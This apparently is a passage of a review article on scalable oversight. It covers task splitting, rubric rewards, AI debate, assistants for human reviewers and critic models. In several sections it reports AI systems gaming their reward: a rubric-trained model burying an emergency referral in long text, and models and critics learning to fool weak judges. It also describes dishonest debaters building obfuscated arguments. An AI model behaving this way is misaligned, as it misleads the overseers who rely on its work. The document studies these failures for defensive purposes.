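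Splitting items into subtasks also hid the AI's doubt. The researchers had chosen these items because the AI was unsure of its answers, yet it answered 80 percent of the subtasks itself, with an average confidence of 0.94. Even if that confidence was accurate and the mistakes were independent, it would get all seven or so of its answers on an item right only about 65 percent of the time. For some logic puzzles, GPT-5 mini translated each character's statement into formal logic with a confidence of 1.00 but never listed solving the puzzle as a subtask.

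In the paper's description of the method and interface, participants see the AI's proposed answers to the subtasks, but in its results section they answer without seeing them. The inconsistency matters because Xu and colleagues use the second version to explain why splitting, unlike the two-answer method, showed no sign of overreliance. For deception, they propose telling the splitter what kind of task it has, or asking whether each part of the conversation seems suspicious. They had not yet tested either idea.

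### Scoring by checklist

A rubric divides the judgement of an answer into separate criteria, such as whether the answer recommends emergency care, rather than dividing the text itself. Developers use rubrics to train language models on questions that have no answer key. An AI judge marks each criterion, and the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets becomes the reward.

In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), weaker AI judges graded reliably when they had a scoring standard. Nearly all of the benefit came from the official answer. With that answer alone, the judges agreed as closely as with the full rubric, although they gave somewhat higher marks. Without any standard, the judges had to work out the answer themselves, so their ability mattered. Rubrics are therefore safest where someone already knows the right answer.

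Medical advice has no single right answer, and a rubric can reward worse advice. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on medical questions with a rubric reward. Its score on the rubric criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria, which physicians had written and the training did not use, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When someone wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which was not to bury the emergency referral in a long text.

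The reward adds up the scores on each criterion, so an answer can make up for missing the crucial one by meeting several easy ones. The researchers checked this before any training by editing answers to 300 cases. Naming a specific medical item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

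An experiment tested whether adding up the criteria caused the loss. It kept the wording of every criterion but put the criteria into groups that counted only if all their members held, which recovered a third of the loss. Suppose a model meets the three criteria in a group 90, 90 and 20 percent of the time. In a sum, the same improvement on any of them raises the score equally. If all three must hold, improvement on the hard one raises the score 4.5 times as much as improvement on an easy one, because the gain depends on how often the other two hold.

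The full method also gives each group a condition that voids it, such as delaying urgent care. It raised the score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 36.8 and the rubric score to 35.0. The untrained model still did better on the physicians' criteria, partly because its answers were cautious and left out most of what the rubric required. An AI judge applied both sets of criteria, and no clinician confirmed the result. The damage also depended on the subject. Judges not shown the rubric preferred the untrained model's answers in medicine and the trained model's in writing and dialogue, and they disagreed about science.

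*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) had already reported the same reversal and attributed it to what the rubrics left out. In its experiments, judges with the rubric preferred the trained model, and judges without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. The regrouping experiment removed a third of the loss without changing the criteria, which shows that the combining step causes some of it. Omissions may well explain part of the remaining two thirds.

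Grouping also brings back some of the difficulty that splitting removed, because the judge must consider several requirements at once, which AI judges do badly. Mahmoud and colleagues examined 53,447 cases in which the training judge credited a criterion that three stronger judges all rejected. In about a third of them, the criterion required two things and the answer contained only one. A better training judge wrongly credited about one-seventh as many criteria, but the mix of mistakes was almost the same.

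Another repair, *Rubric Dropout* (2026), scores answers on a random part of the rubric at each training step. This makes it harder for a model to learn a template that pleases the judge, but it does not help with a quality that no criterion mentions. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, found that some parts of the rubric score fell while the total rose. Their method compares answers on each quality separately and recovers missing qualities from overall preferences between answers. In the medical experiment, giving the judge the whole list for a single overall score recovered nearly 40 percent of the loss, slightly more than grouping the same criteria did. The last two repairs restore some of the overall judgement that the rubric had replaced.

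Human experts also make mistakes in the combining step. In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) checked 48 expert-written rubrics and found that 10 gave more weight to requirements that an expert panel considered less essential.

### Pieces that remain matters of judgement

Even when a task is split well, competent people can disagree on some of the resulting questions. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), readers scored Korean essays with a rubric. Their agreement, where 1 is perfect, was 0.82 for the total score but 0.41 for creativity and 0.23 for natural phrasing. Two formal criteria, on which scores were close to the maximum, accounted for 45 percent of the gap between the AI-written and student essays. The sample was small, but the results show how a total score can look reliable while readers disagree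 about the qualities that are hardest to judge.

Clear wording does not settle every disagreement either. In an example from *Judging the Judges* (2026), a rubric required an answer to say that nobody should override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow, but the answer argued that overriding it could be justified. AI judges can give very different rewards to such a direct violation because they differ in how strictly they apply the rule.

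In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute see this as a weakness of scalable oversight in general. Most methods assume that one person can answer each subtask clearly and correctly. The paper's example is judging whether a new AI system is scheming, meaning that it pursues a hidden objective. One subtask might be to decide how relevant an experiment on a different, deliberately flawed model is to that question. Experts may well disagree, and a wrong answer could undermine every conclusion that relies on the experiment.

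They reply that splitting still helps as long as people can judge each subtask more reliably than the whole. That is reasonable, but the subtasks may have to be much easier. Suppose a reviewer judges a whole question correctly 70 percent of the time, and each of five pieces correctly 90 percent of the time. If the final verdict needs all five and the mistakes are independent, it is right only 59 percent of the time. The reviewer would have to be right on about 93 percent of the pieces to match the original 70 percent. The requirement is lower when the combining rule lets good pieces outweigh a bad one, but that kind of rule also let easy criteria hide a missed referral in the medical rubric. Bowkis and colleagues consider it an open question whether the subtasks in this kind of research are easier at all. They suggest testing methods on tasks that an expert can judge and a non-expert cannot,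 so that the researchers know the right answer.

Even if each subtask is reliable, combining the results is still a problem. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten research papers that each give sound evidence that a system is not scheming, but all share an assumption that nobody has noticed. Suppose a safe system always passes the test in each paper, a scheming one passes half the time, and the reader initially puts the probability of scheming at 50 percent. If the tests are independent, ten passes reduce that probability to about 0.1 percent. Now suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the shared assumption is false, in which case a scheming system would pass all ten tests. The probability of scheming is then about 17 percent. A reviewer who checked every paper and found no mistakes could underestimate the risk by a factor of more than 100.

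Relying on fewer papers would make the shared assumptions easier to find. An AI agent could choose the most important papers, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that the reviewer would then have to trust the agent's choice.

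## Debate: checking one branch instead of all of them

In debate, a second AI chooses what to check and wins by exposing the first one's mistakes. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). The two AIs take opposite sides before a human judge, and one's win is the other's loss, so each has a reason to point out what the other would like to hide. The proposal relies on the claim that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie.

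Debate is mainly a training method. The judge's verdict determines which debater is rewarded, and after training the system can answer without an opponent. A reviewer deciding whether to accept a particular report can also use debate, but then the debate has to be about that report.

### One path through the tree

In the tree built from the 64-claim report, checking everything takes 85 verdicts. In a debate, the AI that wrote the report defends it and a second AI attacks it. The attacker picks the main point it considers weakest, the defender gives the four smaller points that support it, and the attacker picks again. After three choices the dispute is about one claim, which the reviewer checks. This takes ten minutes, plus the time to follow the three choices, compared with 640 minutes to check all 64 claims. A fourth level of splitting would raise the number of claims to 256 but add only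 one choice. In general, if each point splits into b smaller points and the tree has d levels of splitting, the reviewer follows d choices and checks one claim instead of b^d.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes how debate could work for a large code change. The attacker says that one function returns a wrong value. The defender traces the function step by step, and the attacker objects to one call to a library. The defender quotes the library's documentation, and the attacker replies that the live system runs a different version. The reviewer then only has to look up a version number, not understand the whole change.

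In *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), Brown-Cohen, Irving and other colleagues calculated how much of a debate a judge has to read. One side writes down every step of a computation, and the other points to a step that does not follow from the ones before it. The judge reads where that step is and checks only that one. For a computation of s simple steps, the judge reads at most log₂(s) + 3 bits (0s or 1s). That is about 23 bits for a million steps and 24 for two million.

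The proof assumes both sides have unlimited computing power, so the attacker always finds the faulty step. Real debaters have limits, and an attacker can lead the reviewer to a mistake only if it knows where the mistake is. The reviewer must also be able to judge the last step. In the 64-claim report, an attacker that spots the wrong figure can take the reviewer straight to it. It can do the same with the mistake that only a specialist would see, but the reviewer may pass it anyway unless the two sides can narrow the dispute to something a non-specialist can look up.

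In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) tested debate with human debaters and judges. Their work suggests that the last step, judging a bottom-level claim, is harder than it sounds. In honest arguments they mapped out for physics questions, the two sides' estimates for a bottom-level claim differed by at most about four percentage points. A judge would often have needed to be at least 99 percent sure of a claim to side with the honest debater.

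They also had to deal with dishonest debaters whose claims were each correct but misleading in combination. An attacker who may dispute only one claim cannot expose this. So they added a question to each round about which answer is better given everything both sides have claimed, and let the attacker dispute the response to that question instead of an individual claim. Under such a rule, an attacker who notices that two claims in the report contradict each other can say so.

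### Flaws that neither side can find

Barnes and Christiano found a weakness in debate that they could not fix, the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can often build a long argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. Both sides know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows which step contains the error.

Barnes and Christiano's simplest example uses RSA-2048, a very large number that nobody knows how to factor. To argue that it has no prime factors, a dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that there are none below X and none above X. A quick test proves that the number does have factors, so one of the two claims must be false. To say which, the honest debater would have to factor the number. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this particular case would fool a judge, because the honest debater could explain that the quick test is much easier to check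 than a search for factors. But as far as they could tell, they could construct less obvious cases for every physics question they studied.

The method is fairly general. The debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues for the subclaim, uses it to support the answer, and repeats the procedure many times. The debater never needs to know which subclaims are false.

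An attacker who cannot locate the flaw can only guess. Suppose one of the 64 claims is false and the attacker picks a branch at random at each level. The chance of reaching the false claim is 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4, or about 1.6 percent. The chance of finding it in ten such debates is about 15 percent. A 95 percent chance requires 191 debates, or nearly 32 hours at ten minutes each. The reviewer could check every claim once in under 11 hours. With six levels instead of three, the chance per debate is 1 in 4,096.

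Failing to find a flaw is also weak evidence that there isn't one. If the reviewer initially thinks the report is equally likely to have one hidden flaw or none, making ten random checks without finding one lowers the probability of a flaw only from 50 to about 46 percent.

The judge can't just believe an attacker who says there must be a mistake somewhere without saying where, because a dishonest attacker can say the same about a sound argument that is long and depends on every step. But a judge who ignores the complaint will accept obfuscated arguments. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can support an argument only if random checks would expose a faulty one, either because it is short or because it would take many flaws to overturn it. They believe that many important decisions can't rest on arguments that meet this condition.

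One solution is to make the defender write out the whole argument in steps a person could check. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this a significant sacrifice, since the defender of the code change would have to document how and why every piece of it works. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that it may not even be possible, because the version of a computation that people can judge may be far too long for an AI to produce, even when the version an AI can judge is short.

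### Making the defender find the error

Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras first published in 2025, requires the side that proposed the argument to find the error. One AI, the prover, splits the claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true. The prover then picks a subclaim whose probability it considers wrong, says whether the probability is too high or too low, and splits that subclaim further. This repeats until a person judges the last subclaim. The prover gains in proportion to the estimator's error if it named the right direction and loses the same amount if it did not. It also gets smaller rewards along the way for catching the estimator in an inconsistency between one round and the next.

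Suppose a conclusion is false because one of four subclaims is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator can say that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the one. It then gives each subclaim a 75 percent chance of being true while still holding that the conclusion is false. If a person judged the next subclaim immediately, a prover that picked one at random and called 75 percent too low would gain 0.25 three times in four and lose 0.75 once in four. The prover would gain nothing on average, so the estimator would have defeated an obfuscated argument without finding the flaw.

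Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover in this protocol can win against any estimator if it can answer every subquestion and its way of splitting the claim is stable. They also prove that for any prover, even a dishonest one, some estimator with only moderately more computing power than the prover can keep the prover's average reward close to a limit, which is lower the more often the prover's original answers are wrong.

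Stability means that the conclusion must not depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of the subclaims. If each subclaim's answer is wrong with a probability of at most ε, the conclusion may change with a probability of at most ρ × ε, where ρ is a fixed number. Without stability, a dishonest estimator could completely deny a true conclusion that needs 100 true subclaims by saying that exactly one of them fails and that each is equally likely to be the one. Its probability for each subclaim would be only one percentage point off, so the honest prover would receive almost no reward for pointing out the error.

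Because of this condition, the protocol rejects some sound arguments. If a true claim can be supported only by a delicate argument, the prover loses. For the reviewer, this means false alarms rather than missed errors, which is why Brown-Cohen and colleagues say the protocol errs on the side of safety. Mathematical proofs are an obvious example of delicate arguments, because one wrong step invalidates them. The researchers suggest that software could check the mathematical parts of an argument, leaving debate for the rest.

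The splits must also be small, because the computation the estimator needs grows more than eightfold with each extra subclaim. The guarantee against dishonest provers holds on average over many questions, not for each one. The proof shows only that a good estimator exists. Its procedure for constructing one needs the correct answers, so training would have to find the estimator some other way. The main theorem in an earlier preprint was wrong because of how the preprint defined stability, and three researchers who later joined as authors found and fixed the error.

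### Throwing out fragile arguments

In October 2026, Li and Xun, two of those three, and their colleagues published a simpler protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. Its rules require the argument to be stable. The defender splits the claim into subclaims and says which are true. If the attacker can show that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the subclaims, the defender loses at once. Otherwise the attacker draws one subclaim at random, with a higher chance for those that matter more to the conclusion, and the debate continues on that subclaim. The attacker needs to understand how the argument fits together, but doesn't need to know which part of it is false.

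Suppose a claim counts as true if most of 99 published papers support it, and the defender says 66 do. If the claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 must be wrong, so a random draw finds a wrong one about a quarter of the time. If the defender says only 50 papers support the claim, one wrong paper is enough to overturn it, and a random draw might find that paper just 2 percent of the time. In this second case, the attacker can object that the argument is too fragile. The value of ρ, the same measure as in prover-estimator debate, is about 4 in the first case and 50 in the second. With d levels, each debate exposes a false conclusion with probability at least 1/ρ^d.

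This does little for the 64-claim report if every claim in it must hold. Then ρ is 4 at each split, and the chance per debate is 1 in 64, the same as blind guessing. If instead each point in a report needs only a majority of 99 supporting statements, and the defender says that all 99 are true, a point can be false only if at least 50 of its statements are false. So ρ is just under 2, and a debate over three levels exposes a false conclusion at least one time in eight. This tree has nearly a million leaves, but 23 debates find the fault about 95 percent of the time. At ten minutes each, they fit into the reviewer's 240 minutes.

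This guarantee holds for each individual question, unlike the one for prover-estimator debate, and honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it can use human judgement only by putting questions to the judge, which is how all the theory of debate has treated judges so far. If that is right, a reviewer facing a long argument in which everything must hold cannot expect cleverer rules of this type to help, and would do better to ask for an argument with more evidence than it needs.

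### What happened when judges read debates

The theory assumes that the judge always settles the last step correctly, so experiments test what real judges do. In many early experiments, the judge had to answer questions about a story without reading it, while the debaters could quote from it. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debate helped in this setting, and that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate. They compared it with consultancy, in which one AI argues for a single answer that is wrong half the time. *Confirmation bias* reports that judges agreed more with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result.

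The advantage shrinks when the judge can see everything. In another 2024 study, led by Zachary Kenton at Google DeepMind, debate on tasks such as mathematics, coding and logic did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) concludes that some of the earlier gains came from debaters fetching evidence, not from better checking. It adds that consultancy can be an artificially weak comparison, since it may force an AI to defend an answer it would not endorse.

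For the newest of these experiments, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 judges with no special knowledge of the subject and divided them among several procedures. In the basic procedure, a participant chose between two statements about a little-known scientific or technical development, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half the participants began with a false general belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after a debate, but did not really change after a conversation with a single consultant (51.3 percent before and 48.8 percent after).

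Carro and colleagues read this as support for debate, and their test shows that more people moved towards the right answer than away from it. But the debate group started below the 50 percent expected from guessing, so even a debate that only confused people would have raised its score. The group's final score of 57.6 percent corresponds to 53 correct answers from 92 people, and random guessing would do at least that well about 9 percent of the time. With groups of this size, the nine-point lead over the consultancy group could also be luck. Even if the improvement is real, a reviewer with 57.6 percent accuracy gets more than four verdicts in ten wrong.

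Combining several judges gave better results. With votes weighted by confidence, groups of judges were 45.8 percent accurate before the debate and 65.3 percent accurate after it. Letting judges discuss the question after the debate did not improve accuracy further. Voting brings back some of the work that debate removed, because several people have to read every debate.

People did somewhat better in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), judging claims about COVID-19 correctly 70.1 percent of the time. Debate beat consultancy for both human and AI judges.

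Replacing the human judge with a weaker AI would save even more time, but the results vary by model. In Carro and colleagues' experiments without planted beliefs, reading debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3 to 79.0 percent and that of the small model Gemma-3-4B from 72.3 to 47.5 percent, slightly worse than guessing.

### When one critique is enough

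Elasky and colleagues tried to find out when debate works. A stronger model solved a programming problem or a logic puzzle, a second copy of it agreed or disagreed with the solution, and after some argument a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. In the baseline, the same solver argued for its solution with no critic. The judges' score measured how well they recognised both right and wrong solutions. With a critic, the score rose by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models and did not clearly change in the other two.

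In the three successful pairings, judges accepted wrong solutions less often, by 7.3 to 10 percentage points, and rejected right ones about as often as before. So the critic made them better at telling good work from bad, not just more suspicious. In these pairings, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the two failures, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked the solutions much less often with a critic than without one, summarising the critic's view instead. Because these two differences occurred together, the five pairings can't show which matters more.

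A single critique delivered nearly all of the benefit while using fewer resources, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. This is probably the most useful result in the debate literature for a reviewer with limited time, though it comes from AI judges on tasks where a program can check the answer.

The later rounds may matter more in training, when the models learn to exploit the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed about as good at telling right from wrong, and the model's accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent and held. Accuracy peaked at 72.6 percent without a critic and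 reached 77.3 percent with training on the true answers. When the researchers weakened the judge further, the model fooled it sooner, but letting the model reply to the critique made up for this.

The critic also learned to fool the judge. In early runs its critiques grew longer and longer until it won on almost every problem, right or wrong, because the judge favoured long texts. Limiting critiques to 150 words stopped this. Kenton and colleagues think that training with debate probably leads to such exploitation unless the rules restrain the players. They also acknowledge that the word limit can keep a critic from explaining a subtle flaw clearly.

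## AI assistants that supply missing knowledge

An AI assistant can supply the knowledge a reviewer lacks while they work. This is the direct remedy for the specialist mistake in the 64-claim report, which neither splitting nor debate reliably helps a reviewer catch.

Some kinds of help from an assistant are much easier to check than others. A reviewer can open the pages behind search results and quoted evidence. A critique identifies a particular fault, so the reviewer knows where to look. An explanation is harder to judge, because a non-specialist may find a wrong one as convincing as a right one. A reviewer can check a bare verdict, such as "inaccurate", only by redoing the whole task. Reviewers cannot check a confidence score on a single item, because calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and actual accuracy, can be measured only over many items with known answers.

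A reviewer who cannot check an AI assistant's advice will repeat its mistakes. Suppose the reviewer alone judges specialist claims correctly 60 percent of the time and the assistant does so 85 percent of the time. A reviewer who always follows the assistant will be right 85 percent of the time. One who follows it on 70 percent of the claims, with no idea which advice is bad, and relies on their own judgment for the rest will be right 77.5 percent of the time. Complementarity, in which a person and an AI together are more accurate than either alone, requires the reviewer to overrule the assistant mainly when it is wrong, which takes some of the knowledge the assistant was meant to supply.

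### The break-even point

Suppose an assistant raises reviewers' accuracy by g percentage points on the items where it is right, lowers it by l points where it is wrong, and is right on a share p of the items. The average change in accuracy is

p × g − (1 − p) × l

which is positive only when p is greater than l/(g + l). If good advice helps as much as bad advice hurts, the assistant has to be right more than half the time. If bad advice hurts three times as much, it has to be right more than three-quarters of the time.

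The relevant p is the assistant's accuracy on the items people review with its help. Organisations often give people the cases on which an AI performs poorly, so p can be far below the AI's overall accuracy. The rule also gives all mistakes equal weight and leaves out the time it takes to read the advice.

### Showing the evidence without the verdict

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, reports the most detailed test of what an assistant should show. The test used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot, now called Gemini, had given to real users. Three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority label counted as correct. The researchers built an AI fact-checker that splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, selects quotes, explains what they imply and gives a verdict. They ran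 it 50 times per sentence, took the most common verdict, and used the share of valid runs that agreed with it as the confidence score.

The AI was right on 87.7 percent of all the sentences but on only 60.5 percent of the 280 where its confidence was 62 percent or lower. The main results concern those 280, which people would judge if the AI handled the rest. The AI assistant did worse on them than people working without its help.

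The researchers recruited raters online, without selecting them for skill at fact-checking, and divided them into ten groups of about 70. One group had no assistance, eight each saw a different selection from the AI's output, and one saw two complete write-ups arguing for opposite verdicts, much like a one-round debate. All the raters could search the web themselves, and those with assistance read warnings that it might mislead them. The table shows accuracy for five of the ten groups.

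| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotes | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| Two write-ups with opposite verdicts | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

The caption to one of the paper's charts gives unaided accuracy as 69.3 percent, but the appendix gives 67.3 percent, which fits the split because 0.605 × 71.3 + 0.395 × 61.5 is about 67.4. The 45 percent does not appear in the paper, but it follows from the group's overall accuracy and its 86 percent accuracy when the AI was right.

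In a talk about the project, *Scalable Oversight*, Sophie Bridgers explained why the researchers split their results by whether the AI was right. An overall gain can look promising even if the assistant makes raters worse whenever it is wrong. This happened when raters saw the AI's reasoning and verdict. They gained 14.7 points when the AI was right and lost about 16.5 when it was wrong, which left them less accurate than a coin toss in those cases. For raters to break even, the AI had to be right about 53 percent of the time. It was right 60.5 percent of the time, so the average gain was about 2.4 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

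Quotes without a verdict raised accuracy when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong, so they have no break-even point. One likely reason is that an AI can collect useful quotes and still draw the wrong conclusion from them. A program also checked that each quote matched the text the search had returned, so the quotes were genuine. But the AI chose which quotes to show, and a reviewer who reads only those may miss evidence on the other side.

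Raters who saw the AI's confidence score alongside its reasoning and verdict still relied on the AI too much, even though the score was at most 62 percent on all 280 sentences, which was a fair warning. The researchers also offered some groups a bonus equal to an hour's pay for reaching 80 percent accuracy. On the sentences that the AI got wrong, unaided raters did better with the bonus than without it (67.1 percent against 61.4), so effort mattered there. But with the same bonus, raters who saw the reasoning and verdict still did significantly worse on those sentences than unaided raters.

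The evidence that wrong verdicts do harm is stronger than the evidence that quotes help. For the two groups that saw reasoning and a verdict, the loss when the AI was wrong had a p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if the help had no effect) below 0.001. The overall gain from quotes had a p-value of 0.023, but it was the best of nine comparisons with the same unaided group. If none of the nine kinds of help had any effect, the best result would still look at least that good roughly one time in five. Quotes also produced no significant gain among raters who had a bonus or in a later experiment with more practised raters.

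All the forms of assistance slowed raters down, and the search results and quotes were among those that slowed them most. If all raters had the same amount of time, the six-point advantage of quotes would probably shrink, since unaided raters could use the extra time to search more carefully.

The two opposing write-ups seem to have had no effect. Jain and colleagues suspect that raters ignored them, because they contained twice as much text as any other form of help. The AI had also not been trained to argue both sides, so the result is weak evidence against debate.

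The figures in the table can also be used to estimate how accurate an assistant must be before its verdict is worth showing. If raters' accuracy on the cases the AI gets right, and on those it gets wrong, stayed the same whatever its success rate, quotes would be the better choice as long as the AI was right less than about 74 percent of the time. Above about 76 percent, the AI alone would be more accurate than a rater with either kind of help. Reasoning with a verdict would be best only between those two rates. In practice the thresholds would move, since sentences that are easier for the AI are often easier for people too.

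### Two suggested answers

Xu and colleagues tested a more direct kind of assistance on the same 122 questions where splitting into subtasks had failed. GPT-5 mini gave its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, and 46 participants then gave their own answers. The accuracy of individual answers, rather than majority answers, rose from 28.4 to 38.3 percent. The AI alone scored 37.7 percent.

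Participants' accuracy rose from 43.5 to 60.9 percent on the 46 questions the AI got right, and from 19.3 to 24.6 percent on the 76 it got wrong. The second gain could easily be due to chance. About two-thirds of the total improvement came from the questions the AI got right. Since participants did not do worse on the others, this kind of help would have helped however often the AI was wrong, but it barely raised their overall score above the AI's.

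The AI gave two answers, so the second could be right when its main answer was wrong, which may explain part of the small gain on those questions. Participants adopted a suggestion 77 percent of the time when the AI was right and 61 percent when it was wrong. On the questions it got wrong, those who adopted a suggestion were right 22.0 percent of the time, compared with 28.9 percent for those who rejected it. Xu and colleagues call this overreliance, although accuracy was lower than for unaided answers on only some individual questions.

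The 122 items came from a set of 191 doubtful ones. On 15 of the 191, most people were right unaided but most were wrong after seeing two wrong suggestions. Eight of these were questions of fact that people could have looked up. Others involved long logical expressions or choosing the caption that suited a cartoon. Xu and colleagues think that people take a suggestion as a shortcut when checking it would be tedious, and that suggestions help most when they make checking easier, for example by telling a reader what to look for in a long story. With only about three answers per question, though, some majorities would have changed by chance.

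The suggestions also helped people spot deception in six transcripts they had at first judged innocent. The AI assistant was malicious in all six, so people who had simply become more suspicious would have improved just as much. The unaided group also had access to AI, because the rules allowed participants to use the internet and other AI tools as long as they did not rely on AI alone.

### Ignoring good advice

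On 20 of the same 191 items, most participants answered wrongly even though one of the suggestions was right. Some of these items were questions about long stories, and readers had apparently made up their minds before looking at the suggestions. On puzzles and graduate-level science questions, the right answer was often the second suggestion, and participants seem to have paid more attention to the first. Google DeepMind's raters also relied too little on the AI. Even after seeing its reasoning and verdict, they were wrong on 14 percent of the sentences that it had judged correctly.

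Seeing an AI make mistakes makes people less willing to use it, but their willingness falls less than its reliability does. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 American adults saw ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. They then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a 50-cent reward if it succeeded. The average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents. At the success rates they had seen, the chance was worth 45, 35 and 25 cents, so people undervalued the tool most when it was most reliable.

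Some of that gap probably comes from risk aversion and from participants' doubts about their own skill, since they had to write the tool's instructions. Failures on easy diagrams did not lower bids significantly more than failures on hard ones. The experiment measured willingness to use a tool, not how people check its work, but a reviewer who dismisses an assistant after a few mistakes also loses its good advice.

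### Quotes from a court file

In some work, reviewers know the rules but can't find the relevant facts quickly enough. Staff at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, for example, review as many as 30,000 requests a year for default judgments in debt-collection cases. A default judgment is a court ruling in favour of the side that sued, usually because the other side never responded. The staff have about four minutes to check each request against more than a dozen legal requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 granted requests and found that 4 percent had defects that should have prevented any judgment and 10 percent should have led to a smaller one.

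Worledge and colleagues built an assistant that looks for evidence on each requirement. A language model first picks out relevant quotes and tables from the case files, which average about 55 pages. A program then searches the originals for each passage and discards any it can't find. The model then recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied", with an explanation that cites the remaining passages. The reviewer can click a citation to see the original page, with the passage highlighted when possible.

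Sixty-six law students received 80 minutes of training and were then randomly assigned to review cases with or without the assistant. Each student had 12 cases and up to ten minutes for each. Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9 percent faster. Wrong decisions fell from roughly 165 to 90 out of 1,428.

Here the assistant gave a verdict as well as quotes, and the gains were still larger than the losses from overreliance. One reason is that about 93 percent of its recommendations were right, so a wrong one would have to lower accuracy about 13 times as much as a right one raised it to cancel out the benefit. Students sometimes followed wrong recommendations on requirements that unaided students judged correctly, but they caught most of the assistant's mistakes.

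Students with the assistant were also better at telling faulty cases from sound ones, not just more inclined to object. For minor defects, which a corrected filing could fix, unaided students rejected 86 percent of the faulty cases and 31 percent of the sound ones. Students with the assistant rejected 89 percent of the faulty cases and 18 percent of the sound ones, raising d′ from about 1.6 to 2.1. Most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. The figures for the worst defects, those that should prevent judgment, are much less certain because the sample included only 11 of them. Unaided students caught about eight, and students with the assistant caught about nine.

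The assistant helped most with requirements that involved searching through many pages. It reduced errors by 62 percent in checks of the balance owed when the original lender wrote off the debt, and by 47 percent in checks of the date of last payment. It made almost no difference to accuracy when students only had to compare the amounts in two documents. Checking whether a cited page gives the right date is much faster than finding the page, and a law student already knows enough to do it. If an assistant told the same students whether a drug was dangerous, they would lack the knowledge to check its answer, which would put them in the same position as Google DeepMind's raters or a worse one.

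The assistant's recommendations alone were about 92.7 percent accurate, and the students who used them were about 93.7 percent accurate. The assistant clearly made the students more accurate. But the difference between the two figures was not statistically significant, so the study does not show that the students improved on the assistant's recommendations.

The comparison may understate what the assistant could do for a busy court. The students had a checklist and more than twice the time that court staff have. They were also much stricter than the court, which had granted all 92 requests in a random sample, including six in which the researchers found major defects. But the students were new to the task and used the assistant for only one session. Court staff who grew used to it over several months might stop opening the cited pages. Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study at the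 court.

### Critics that find real and imaginary faults

In 2022 Saunders and colleagues trained a language model to critique answers to questions. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues used the same basic design at OpenAI to train CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that criticises code written by ChatGPT (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024).

To find out whether a critic catches a bug, researchers have to know that the bug is there. McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and describe each one as if they had found it in review. The contractors tested the bugs against an AI critic, aiming for it to miss each one at least once in three attempts. They then rated critiques of the altered code without knowing who or what had written them, and the researchers used those ratings to train CriticGPT.

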